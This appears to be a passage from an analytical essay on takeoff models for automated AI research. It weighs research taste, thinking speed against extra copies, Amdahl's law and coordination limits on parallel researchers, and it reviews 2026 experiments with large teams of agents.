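This is the simple feedback loop again, with m in place of λ. Progress accelerates if m is larger than β. The group calls this acceleration a taste-only singularity. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, m is the product *a*·*b* for a company in which only taste improves.

The group sets β by running the model from the 2010s onward and finding the value that reproduces the progress AI has made. The earlier AI 2027 forecast of when AI would become superhuman at coding wrongly assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely. Lifland now points out that even an AI system that made research a million times as fast would achieve little if software had almost reached its limits.

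With Lifland's median parameters from December 2025, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so taste alone doesn't produce an acceleration. One doubling of taste takes about four doublings of software, since 1/0.248 is about 4. Each doubling of software takes 2^(0.315−0.248) times as long as the one before, or about 5% longer. Over four doublings this compounds, and each doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the last. The general rule is

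next doubling time of taste = last doubling time × 2^(β/m − 1)

If the first doubling took 12 months, the fourth would take 21. This loop eventually stalls, but it slows so gradually that AI could improve a great deal first.

The parameters are too uncertain to support firm conclusions from the median case. In 38% of the simulations, m is larger than β and taste alone accelerates progress. In 17%, the doublings shorten at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 forecast. The new results are less dramatic mainly because the group now expects AI to gain taste more slowly.

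A fast takeoff doesn't require a taste-only singularity, because coding and computing power also improve in the full model. In 43% of Lifland's simulations, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within three years, and in 26% it does so within one. His personal forecasts were higher, at 60% and 30%, partly because the model leaves out AI's ability to speed up chip design and production.

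### Changes in 2026

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. All their reasons concerned coding, such as faster progress on tests of long programming tasks. Both forecasters now expect the feedback loop to start earlier, but they had no new evidence about whether research taste would make it accelerate.

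Later in the year, in Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland raised his ratio of top to median researcher taste from 3.7 to 4. He also raised his taste slope, which sets how quickly AI gains taste, from 2.1 to 2.3. He made these changes because of an unpublished test of AI research taste, which also influenced Halstead's figures. Kokotajlo left his own figures unchanged because they were already about as high.

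The table gives a rough estimate of how much these differences matter. It assumes that, if nothing else changes, m rises in proportion to the taste slope and to the logarithm of the ratio. It starts from Lifland's m of 0.248 in December 2025 and keeps β at 0.315.

| Median estimates | Top-to-median ratio | Taste slope | m | Each doubling of taste, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
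| Lifland, December 2025 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 0.25 | about 20% longer |
| Lifland, 2026 | 4 | 2.3 | 0.29 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, 2026 | 4.35 | 2.69 | 0.36 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | 4 | 3 | 0.38 | 11% shorter |

The three forecasters' numbers differ only slightly, but Lifland's give a stall and the other two sets give an acceleration. The calculation is approximate because the forecasters also changed other parts of the model, which might shift β.

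One change to the model makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The model used to let a company benefit from better software immediately, but in reality the company first has to train a new AI system with it. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead now simulate that training run. The return on each improvement may be just as large, but it arrives later, like the delayed neutrons in Yudkowsky's reactor.

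### Nine standard deviations

In the AI Futures Model, a superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median, which puts it about nine standard deviations above the median. Before the model's limits apply, its taste would be 3.7^(9/3), or about 50, times the median researcher's. A reader who had gone through the model with the group had no idea whether someone that far above the median could find research ideas 50 times as good.

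The group replied that the model does include limits on taste, which make its growth slower than exponential, and that an exponential curve is a good approximation around the human range. They checked this against the 12 survey responses by comparing the gain per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top with the gain per standard deviation from the median to the top. If the curve is exponential, the two should be equal. Their ratio was 1.01 if the respondents had 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind.

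This is a sensible check, although the group itself said to take it with a huge grain of salt. The answers are guesses by 12 people, and they cover only the first three of the nine standard deviations. Beyond that, the curve could get steeper or flatter. It would get steeper if, as Davidson suggests, the best researcher has no competition for the hardest discoveries. It could flatten because there may be little left to gain once a researcher nearly always picks the best experiment available. In the pool of 10,000 experiments, with the same spread as before, the best one is worth about 65 times as much as the median one, and a median researcher presumably already does better than choosing at random. To go much further, a researcher would have to think of experiments that aren't in the pool.

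### Whose taste counts

In the model, as AI improves, it replaces the human researchers whose taste is worse than its own. The company's taste is the average taste of all the remaining researchers, including the AI. The same reader pointed out that averaging gives the best researchers very little weight. The top 0.3%, each with a taste of 3.7, contribute only about 1% of the total, even though they may set the direction for everyone else.

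The group accepted the point. They had meant to replace the average with something else but ran out of time, and a faithful version would have to track how much computing power each researcher controls. They also acknowledged that the model doesn't allow for human and AI taste complementing each other. An average can't represent a person and an AI system each noticing bad experiments that the other would have approved.

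Whether a model uses researchers' average taste or only their leaders' taste matters most while AI is still catching up with the best humans. A company that replaces all of its researchers with AI of top-human taste multiplies its average taste by about 3.4. If only its leaders' taste counts, and they are already that good, the company gains no taste until AI surpasses them. Once AI does all the research, the average taste and the leaders' taste are the same, so the choice doesn't affect the condition for a taste-only singularity.

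Taste may also be less separate from coding than the model assumes. Deciding how to write a function and deciding what a laboratory should study next could be two ends of one range of skills that runs from small tasks to large ones. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by a group that measures AI capabilities, treats research taste and software engineering as a single skill. If that is more accurate, AI that gets better at programming will also get better at choosing experiments, and the ceiling on coding labor matters less.

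METR also criticizes the AI Futures Model for depending too heavily on a trend in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. Changing one assumption about that trend could move the predicted date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. The group has since added two other ways to estimate the date, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. This criticism concerns when the loop starts, not whether m is larger than β.

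### Can taste grow without new experiments?

Another reader objected to treating taste as a general ability. In this reader's account, taste consists of rules of thumb that researchers learn from their own or other people's experiments. The rules go out of date as the field advances. For example, a rule learned from training small models may fail for large ones. Reading every textbook and interviewing every expert would give an AI system a one-time boost of unclear size. After that, it would need a continuing supply of new experiments, which require chips.

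This seems to me the most serious objection, because a taste-only singularity requires taste to keep improving while the supply of experiments stays about the same.

If the field moves twice as fast, old rules go out of date twice as fast, but researchers still have only 100 experiments a month to learn new ones from. Taste could then stop keeping up with effective compute, which would lower m.

AI would have some advantages in getting more from each experiment. A human researcher learns closely from a limited number of experiments, whereas every copy of an AI system could learn from all of a company's results. One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's argument proposed training AI to predict the outcomes of tens of thousands of small and large experiments. The AI could then skip experiments with predictable results and run those likely to be most informative. Training a person this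 way would be very hard, but the results provide fairly clean feedback for AI. Software improvements might also help AI learn more from fewer examples.

How far this goes depends on whether lessons from cheap experiments carry over to expensive ones. The same uncertainty affects the group's estimate of how quickly AI gains research taste, which is based on AI's progress in other skills. A chess program can practice against itself millions of times at almost no cost. If feedback was as easy to get for the other skills in the group's comparison, AI may take longer than the group estimates to pass through the human range in research taste, because testing a judgment can require a large training run.

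## The view that thinking speed is worth more than extra copies

An AI company can get ten times as much thinking done by running ten times as many AI researchers or by making each one think ten times as fast. The extra speed is usually worth more.

Suppose ten researchers start work on Monday with the same knowledge, and each idea takes a week to try. Several of them will probably pick the same promising idea, and none will learn from the others' results until Friday. One researcher who thinks ten times as fast finishes the first idea by lunchtime on Monday. By Friday evening this researcher has also tried ten ideas, but chose each one knowing how the earlier ones had turned out.

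A researcher who thinks ten times as fast can do ten people's jobs one after another, and can also get through steps that must be done in order, which ten people can't divide among themselves. So if the work consists entirely of thinking, a tenfold gain in speed should be worth at least as much as ten times the staff. A group may still do better if its members know different things, but copies of one AI system have much the same knowledge.

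### Thirty copies at thirty times the speed

In the growth equation, the parallelization penalty λ applies to the number of researchers but not to their speed. Davidson and Houlden use this distinction to estimate the initial jump in progress when AI takes over AI research. If N is the number of copies per human researcher, s is their speed relative to a person, and computing power for experiments stays constant, then

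pace of progress = constant × (N^λ·s)^α

The exponent α, the weight of thinking in research input, reduces both gains, since neither more copies nor faster ones add any chips.

Davidson and Houlden assume that there are 30 copies for each human researcher and that each copy thinks 30 times as fast. With their medians of α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, the number of copies speeds up progress by a factor of 30^(αλ), or about 2.8, and their thinking speed adds a further factor of 30^α, or about 5.5. Together, these make progress about 15 times as fast.

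The same 900-fold increase in thinking is worth more when more of it takes the form of speed:

| Copies per human researcher | Speed of each copy | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 7.7 times as fast |
| 30 | 30 | 15 times as fast |
| 1 | 900 | 30 times as fast |

The company would need about 290 copies per human to match a thirtyfold gain in speed with copies alone. If λ were 1, all three rows would give 30.

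The factor of 15 lies between the estimates of 10 and 28 that Davidson and Houlden derived from two ways of asking AI researchers about the speed-up. They settled on a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will probably have made some of the easiest improvements before full automation.

Their main simulation, which covers what happens after the jump, has no separate term for speed, because it converts every improvement into extra copies. At the median values, a doubling of speed should count as about 1.7 doublings of copies. That conversion gives the right pace, but the simulation can't show what would happen if a company put more of its gains into speed.

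### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Few people have reliable intuitions about researchers who think 50 times as fast as they do. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) suggest imagining slower research instead. They describe three companies that use the same total computing power, measured in years of running one H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

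| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company's after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

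NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. SlowCorp has a fiftieth of the time, a fifth of the staff and nobody better than today's median researcher. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves.

AutomatedCorp is an imagined company with 200,000 AI researchers who each think 50 times as fast as a person, so they do 50 years of work in one. Its advantage over NormalCorp is about as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, so Greenblatt and Lifland infer that its research should go at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp's, and their best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects full automation to make little difference has to explain why having only a week would slow SlowCorp down so much.

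Davidson and Houlden's equation gives similar results. With the same exponents and no adjustment for researcher quality, NormalCorp makes progress about 11 times as fast as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp about 23 times as fast as NormalCorp. But this is weak confirmation, because the equation is built on the assumption that the thought experiment is meant to support, which is that a fiftyfold gain in speed raises the rate of progress by the same factor that a fiftyfold loss lowers it.

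Greenblatt and Lifland concede that the comparison could fail in several ways. Extra staff may be less useful the more a company already has, so they cut SlowCorp's staff only fivefold while raising AutomatedCorp's fiftyfold. Each change alters labor by a factor of about three if λ is 0.7 below 4,000 employees and 0.3 above. People also lose much of a single week to getting started and switching tasks, which makes SlowCorp look worse than it should, so they suggest giving it two weeks.

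Staff quality is another difficulty. SlowCorp loses its best people, while AutomatedCorp keeps them and raises everyone else to their level. If a few excellent researchers do most of the important work, losing them may slow research more than adding thousands like them would speed it up.

NormalCorp may also have found a sensible balance between staff and chips, which both of the other companies upset. A wheat farm with a hundredth of the water would lose most of its crop, but a hundred times the water wouldn't increase the harvest much. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much for AI. The computing power used in the field has grown more than 10-million-fold since 2012, so today's ratio of chips to people is hardly a natural balance. Companies also can't buy faster employees at any price.

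One reply to the view that the benefits of better labor happen to run out near the present human level is a thought experiment about aliens. They think 50 times as slowly as we do, and their AI researchers are only as good as our median ones. These aliens could argue that the benefits run out near their own level, and they would be wrong if research at NormalCorp really is ten times as fast as at SlowCorp.

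This reply is only partly convincing, because it is a good argument against a sudden limit at our own level, but the returns to faster thinking could also decline gradually. The aliens would then lose more from a fiftyfold slowdown than they would gain from a fiftyfold speed-up, and so would we, even though neither of us is in a special position. How much smaller the gain would be depends on how steeply the returns decline, and we can't learn that from the thought experiment.

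One reader objected that SlowCorp would fail for an irrelevant reason. It has 625,000 chips per researcher, and nobody today knows how to use that many. Normal training runs for leading models take longer than the week SlowCorp has, so it couldn't finish one. If the industry had always worked under these conditions, it would have developed much shorter training runs and automated more of its experiments. SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but perhaps by much less than a factor of ten. The reader tried to imagine how fast research would be in such a world and gave up, which seems a serious problem for an argument that relies on intuition.

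Another reader thought that 1,000 research groups might come up with the same 20 insights 50 times over, and so favoured an estimated speed-up of 10 rather than 20. Someone replied that AutomatedCorp's researchers are also 50 times as fast. Even with λ at 0.4, about the harshest penalty this person had heard of, having 50 times as many workers would be worth about as much as working 5 times as fast. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.4 reduces AutomatedCorp's speed-up from 23 to about 15. If the extra workers contributed nothing, it would still be 7. Limits on how many copies can usefully work together therefore matter less if the copies also think much faster.

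The result is more sensitive to the speed figure of 50, which Greenblatt derives in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025). He multiplies factors of 3 for working at all hours, 5 for thinking faster, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for varying the computing power spent on each task and switching to a smaller, faster model where possible. The product is 60, which he rounds down to 50. Coordination arguably belongs with the number of copies, since a researcher working alone has nobody to coordinate with. Removing that factor lowers the speed to 30 and AutomatedCorp's speed-up from 23 to about 18.

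### Trading copies for speed

A company with a fixed stock of chips has to choose between running more copies of a model and running faster ones. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. For every token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. Operators usually run many copies in a batch, so that one reading serves them all. With a smaller batch, each copy gets its next token sooner, but the chips produce fewer tokens in total. Spreading the model over more chips also makes each copy faster, until the chips spend too much of their time exchanging data. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models these limits to find the highest speed available at each cost per token.

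AI companies now sell this choice. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) lists the model at $40 per million output tokens, or $80 in a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast. The model and its quality are the same in fast mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, *Fast mode*. For an earlier model, Opus 4.6, the same speedup cost up to six times the standard price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*.

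These prices are per token, and a faster copy also uses more tokens per hour. A budget that covers 100 copies of Fable 5.2 at normal speed therefore covers only 20 in fast mode. At the old sixfold price, it would have covered about 7.

In Davidson and Houlden's equation, 20 fast copies are better than 100 normal ones if λ is below about 0.57. At the sixfold price, fast mode would have been worth buying only if λ were below 0.34. With their median of 0.6, 100 normal copies would do slightly better. Prices are only a rough guide to what a company pays to run its own AI, but they suggest that the higher cost of speed can cancel out its advantage.

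Greenblatt assumes a more favorable tradeoff between speed and copies. He says a company with AI labor equivalent to a million human researchers could combine 50 of them into one who thinks 50 times as fast, without losing any total labor. Part of that speedup presumably requires no reduction in copies, because AI systems write faster than people even at their cheapest setting. Beyond that, further gains in speed would reduce the number of copies by more than the same factor.

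### What a millionfold improvement might buy

Better software eases the trade-off between speed and number of copies, because the same chips can run more copies and make each one faster and more capable. Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute from better software could give a company about 3 times as many copies, make each one 1.25 times as fast, and improve each copy's rank among human professionals by a factor of 20. He says this is one possible split and may not be the best.

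After six such steps, a millionfold increase, the company has about 1,000 times the copies at 4 times the speed. Greenblatt starts with 20,000 copies, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher and 50 times as fast as a person. He ends with 20 million copies, each 200 times as fast. Measured as copies times speed, the company's AI labor grows from the equivalent of 1 million people to 4 billion, before counting the gain in ability.

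He prefers to measure ability in standard deviations rather than rankings, and estimates a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute. The evidence for this estimate is rough. GPT-4 scored between 0.5 and 1.9 human standard deviations higher than GPT-3.5 on various exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. At the estimated rate of 1.2, the copies end up about six standard deviations above the best humans.

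Greenblatt gives several reasons for not devoting all resources to intelligence. Some work benefits more from extra workers than from smarter ones, and a company would probably run many cheap copies of weaker models anyway. The company would also have to shorten its training runs to fit several generations of AI into a year, which favors smaller and faster models.

With Davidson and Houlden's exponents, 1,000 times the copies would make progress 8 times as fast, while 4 times the speed would make it only twice as fast. Doubling speed helps more than doubling the number of copies, but in this forecast copies double about ten times and speed only twice. So someone could accept that speed is more valuable and still expect most of the later gains to come from copies.

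### When experiments take as long as before

The main objection to all these estimates is that experiments and training runs don't finish sooner because somebody is thinking faster. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If a share w of the time stays as it was and the rest goes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1−w)/s)

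The table applies this to a researcher who spends part of each project waiting for experiments.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 5 times as fast | Thinking 30 times as fast | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1% | 4.8 | 23 | 100 |

A researcher who spends half their time waiting can at most double their pace of work by thinking faster. Davidson and Houlden calculate a factor of 5.5 for a thirtyfold gain in thinking speed, which is possible only if waiting takes up no more than about 15% of the time.

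*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (Newman, 2025) applies Amdahl's law to challenge the AI 2027 forecast, in which AI eventually makes research 2,000 times as fast. Newman imagined AI research as 200 activities that each take up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is little help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work goes no faster, and research as a whole can't become more than 100 times as fast.

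Greenblatt replied that the forecast's superhuman AI researcher is, by definition, at least as good as the best humans at anything that would otherwise hold research up, and 30 times as fast. The ten hard-to-accelerate activities would then also go 30 times as fast, which raises the limit from 100 to 3,000. Newman agreed that his argument had rested mainly on a misreading of the forecast's milestones. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, he still found the very high speed-ups hard to accept, but said his intuition might be wrong.

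Greenblatt's reply covers everything researchers do themselves, but chips would still take as long as before to run experiments. He accepts this and thinks any limit on the speed-up has to come from computing power. He treats pure mathematics as needing no experiments, and expects that a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, running at 1,000 times human speed, would make progress in it more than 1,000 times as fast.

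However, applying Amdahl's law directly to AI research is too pessimistic, because it assumes that fast researchers would run the same experiments as slow ones. They could think for the equivalent of a month about each result before starting the next experiment, or work on other projects while they wait. They could also replace one large experiment with several small ones. Davidson and Houlden's equation puts no limit on this kind of adjustment. With α at 0.5, thinking 10,000 times as fast makes progress 100 times as fast, whereas Amdahl's law with 10% of the time spent waiting limits the speedup to 10 times. The actual speedup is probably somewhere between the two, depending on how far thinking can replace computing power.

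The slow-corporation argument doesn't show that training runs could be sped up to match faster researchers, because Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore that problem. AutomatedCorp has 50 years, so it could spend five of them training a model on 50,000 chips. A real company with researchers 50 times as fast would have to do the same training in a tenth of a year, on 2.5 million chips. One reader doubted that ten times as many chips can make a training run ten times as fast, because moving data around would slow it down.

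Training runs can also get shorter as software improves, since a model that needs half as much computation takes half as long to train on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their simulation in which training time has to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles, so the company gives up some gains in capability to shorten its runs. The chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one barely changed, from 56% to 57%. This suggests that retraining needn't be much of an obstacle, provided researchers can keep shortening the runs. Experiments are harder to shorten, because a smaller or quicker version is only useful if its result still holds for the full-sized model.

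## The view that coordination limits how many researchers can be used

If λ is 0.5 in the idea production function, multiplying the number of researchers by 100 makes progress ten times as fast, whether a company goes from 100 to 10,000 or from a billion to 100 billion. Each extra researcher adds less than the last but always adds something, so under this function, enough researchers could do a century of research in an afternoon.

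Trammell (2026), who heads economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that there is always a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. Whether AI research accelerates then depends partly on how fast that limit rises.

### The robot factory

Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. A second team that repeats the first team's work produces the same blueprint again, which is worth almost nothing, whereas a company can always make twice as many goods with twice as many workers, machines and buildings by setting up a second identical factory.

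Trammell imagines engineers trying to make a factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. However many of today's engineers join the project, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find a possible improvement, install it and test it, and probably repeat this several times. An accurate simulator of the assembly line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. Another example is software that coordinates teams of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

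In this model, effective research is the smaller of two quantities:

effective research = min(R, P)

R is research input, as before, and P is the amount of it that current parallelization technology can use. Standard models in effect treat P as infinite. Trammell thinks this simplification worked because P has usually grown fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the tighter limit.

AI could reverse this by making researchers plentiful. In a later revision of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, which is about the number of human researchers in the world. This capacity has doubled roughly every ten months for six years.

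Trammell and Korinek also give an earlier version of the limit:

growth rate = constant × h(A)·f(K)

K is the capital invested in automated research. The function f rises with K but levels off, so no amount of investment can push the growth rate above a ceiling. The function h describes how better technology raises that ceiling. They thought economists could only speculate about the shape of h.

Jones inferred that ideas get harder to find from the fact that growth stayed flat while the number of researchers multiplied. A ceiling on how many researchers can be used could also explain this. Data on research and growth can't easily distinguish the two explanations, since they identify only the ratio λ/β. Still, it is hard to believe that chip companies paid for 18 times as much research and got nothing from the increase.

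### Three cases

Trammell distinguishes three cases by how fast P rises once AI does all the research. If P keeps up with research input, the standard result holds, including any explosion. If P rises more slowly than research input but faster than steady growth requires, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If P rises just fast enough for steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

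To see what this means for the simple feedback loop, suppose P is proportional to A^ψ. When P is the scarcer quantity, the loop becomes

growth rate = constant × A^(ψλ−β)

Progress accelerates if ψλ is larger than β, or equivalently if ψ·r is above 1. The table uses the values for chips, λ = 1 and β = 0.2, and assumes that the limit already applies during the first doubling of A.

| ψ | Rise in usable researchers per doubling of A | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
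|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (explosion unchanged) | 100% | 12 months | 6.9 months | 4.0 months | 2.3 months |
| 0.6 (explosion delayed) | 52% | 12 months | 9.1 months | 6.9 months | 5.2 months |
| 0.2 (steady growth) | 15% | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0 (stall) | 0% | 12 months | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | 18.2 months |

Technology becomes infinite after 28 months in the top row and after 50 months in the second. The bottom row is worse than any of Trammell's three cases, because a limit that never rises leaves the company with a fixed number of useful researchers while the problems keep getting harder.

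Chips can tolerate a tighter limit on coordination because their r is about 5. With Davidson and Houlden's r of 1.2 for AI software, the number of usable researchers has to rise by 78% with each doubling of software just to keep growth steady. A ψ of 0.6 would only delay the explosion in chips, but it would cause a stall in AI software. The closer r is to 1, the smaller the lag in coordination that would prevent acceleration.

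However, the coordination limit should apply only to actual copies of AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden's r also includes better research taste, which Trammell acknowledges as a separate way for AI to speed up research. Applying the limit to their whole loop would therefore overstate the limit's effect.

P can be estimated only by studying coordination, so a historical estimate of r above 1 no longer settles whether progress accelerates. An estimate below 1 still means a stall, because a limit on how many researchers can be used can't make the loop stronger. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Trammell, allow for such a limit by letting the benefit of extra research effort vary with the amount of effort, so an acceleration in their model can be temporary.

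### Why more chips don't remove the limit

Trammell shows that no company could run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result, however many chips it had. Even if each parameter (an adjustable number that training sets) could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models with 10 trillion parameters. Light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that could store them all. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they choose better after seeing earlier results.

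More chips also allow more training runs side by side, but shortening each run takes better technology, such as faster chips.

Another delay is the time between finding an improvement and using it in the next AI system. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates how much this slows a feedback loop. If each gain leads to a gain twice as large in the next system, the extra progress can at most double with each development cycle, no matter how much research the company does in that time. Burtsev adds that coordination limits could take effect before this limit does.

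### Why AI researchers may coordinate better

A human researcher needs years of education and then months to learn how a laboratory works. A new copy of an AI system can start with all of an existing copy's knowledge and working files. Copies can also exchange code and complete records of experiments. Trammell expects that switching from human to AI researchers could greatly raise the limit on how many researchers can be used, but only once. After that, raising the limit further is a research problem like any other.

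AI researchers presumably won't leave to found competing companies either. Trammell notes that in some growth models this would greatly help technological development. Knowledge would stay inside the company, but two rival companies could still run the same experiments.

Trammell and Korinek mention an advantage of AI that doesn't depend on cooperation between copies. Each extra unit of human research labor has to be another brain, which communicates slowly with the others, but a company with twice the computing power can build one larger AI system instead of running two separate ones. They compare ignoring this to estimating the benefits of a larger population while assuming that everybody has to live on a separate farm, with no cities or laboratories.

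AI teams are currently less diverse than human ones. Trammell warns that copies of one model share its biases, however intelligent the model is. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, who disagreed about it.

A formula from statistics shows how much shared bias can reduce the benefit of pooling copies' judgments. If ρ is the correlation between any two copies' errors, averaging the judgments of N copies is as accurate as averaging those of N/(1+(N−1)ρ) independent judges. With ρ = 0.1, 100 copies are equivalent to about nine independent judges, and a million copies are equivalent to about ten.

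This doesn't apply to copies that each do a different job. A company could prevent much of the duplication by assigning every copy its own research direction. But if copies of the same model choose the directions, their choices will reflect the model's blind spots. Trammell thinks companies could eventually train AI teams to be more diverse than human ones, because neural networks are much easier to change than brains. That seems plausible, though a company would lose some of the convenience of identical copies.

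### Experiments with teams of agents

In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) tested unusually large teams of agents. The agents had six hours, without internet access, to write programs that behave like existing ones, such as the document converter Pandoc. Without a manager to assign work, each agent read what the others were doing, claimed a task, did it, tested the result and merged it into the shared code.

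On the five hardest programs in a set of 200, one agent's code passed an average of 19.3% of the tests. Teams of 8, 32 and 128 agents averaged 20.7%, 26.5% and 28.8%. For Pandoc alone, the score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. Pandoc's average gain per doubling was about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and about 1.4 after that.

The time taken to pass a given share of the tests measures the pace of work, which these scores don't. On Pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check, 32 agents by the one-hour check and 8 agents by the 90-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents took about a third of the time, which implies a λ of about 0.4. This figure is rough because it comes from one program, checked only every half hour. Rebuilding an existing program is probably easier to divide than research, because the agents know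 from the start what the result should do.

The agents also found better ways to organize themselves as the teams grew, although they all had the same instructions. In teams of 128, they chose reviewers with relevant experience. With 1,024 agents, several specialized in combining other agents' work. More capable models may therefore provide some parallelization technology without a separate research effort.

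Tests on tasks closer to research have used much smaller teams. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel did better than one on three of four tasks. On one of these, a programming problem, their average best score was 21% higher. They did no better on the fourth task, which was the closest to AI research and used a small language model called nanochat.

One reason for such disappointing results is that agents duplicate each other's work even when they share notes. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run with four agents working on libexpat, software that reads structured documents. Within 13 minutes, two of them independently chose and built the same feature, one posted a note claiming that line of work, and the other built the next feature as well because it would have learned of the claim only by rereading the right note.

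Giving agents different roles helps. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents tried to speed up kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on AI chips. Teams that shared their experience and had specialized roles produced kernels with running times 1.9% to 27.5% shorter than those from agents working independently, and 1.3% to 33.9% shorter than those from teams that only shared experience. These ranges imply that in at least one of the seven comparisons, sharing without roles produced slower kernels than working independently. *AReaL-RSI* warns that indiscriminate sharing can make agents settle on the same approach too early.

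The best team size may also depend on how the team combines its results. *AI-Supervisor* (2026) used one, three, five or seven agents to look for gaps in existing research. The average quality score was highest with three agents, at 3.39, and fell to 3.19 with seven. But the system kept only gaps that several agents agreed on, so the findings of larger teams had to pass a stricter filter.

Chips and equipment can matter as much as organization. *ENPIRE* (2026) gave each agent its own robot for testing robot training methods, and found that adding more pairs of agents and robots greatly reduced the time needed to find a successful method. This shows the benefit of adding researchers and laboratories together, but not what happens when a million new researchers have to share the existing laboratories.

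Many of these studies also found that progress slows during long runs. This can happen even to an agent working alone, though it is easy to mistake for a limit on team size. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, the four agents on the programming problem improved their average best score by only 1.2% in the second half of their budget. Letting agents communicate didn't prevent such plateaus. On another task, a team that periodically cleared its agents' working sessions ended 15% ahead of agents working in parallel without communication. *ResearchGym* (2026) found that agents' gains on AI research tasks typically leveled off after about nine hours, as they lost track of their own work.

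A formula fitted to the results can also hide a limit. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits one that predicts an AI research system's performance from the number of agents and the running time. The fit is close, but the formula assumes that performance approaches 100% with enough agents or enough time, so it rules out the kind of ceiling that Trammell describes.

### What one success would reveal

Suppose a team of 10,000 agents solves a famous open problem in mathematics in 100 hours. That is a million agent-hours, or about 114 years of continuous work by one agent.

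Such a success wouldn't reveal λ unless somebody also knew how long a smaller team would have taken. If 10,000 agents took 100 hours, then 1,000 agents would have needed 1,000 hours, or about 42 days, with a λ of 1. They would have needed 13 days with a λ of 0.5, and less than 7 with a λ of 0.2. Most of the 10,000 agents may have explored dead ends that somebody had to rule out, or most may have repeated each other's work.

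Even a λ measured in mathematics might not apply to AI research. Mathematics is unusually suited to large teams because agents can work on separate parts of a proof and a computer can check whether the parts fit together. AI labs often need a training run to find out whether two improvements work together. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) raises the possibility that AI developers will struggle to evaluate one set of changes before those changes enable the next round.

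### Measuring the limit

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem for the same length of time. His example is training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. METR (2026) considers the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to do this, a useful test because it resembles real AI research and allows comparison with human progress. METR later estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor.

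Keeping the time fixed helps separate the effect of adding agents from that of running out of easy ideas. If groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents each work for a week from the same starting code, the differences between their speedups show what the extra agents contributed. A constant λ would mean that each tenfold increase in agents multiplies the pace of progress by the same factor. With a limit like Trammell's, that factor would shrink toward 1.

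The experimenters would also have to decide how many chips each team gets. If every team gets the same number, 1,000 agents might do little better than 100 simply because they have to wait for experiments. Giving each agent a fixed number of chips avoids this but makes the largest runs expensive.

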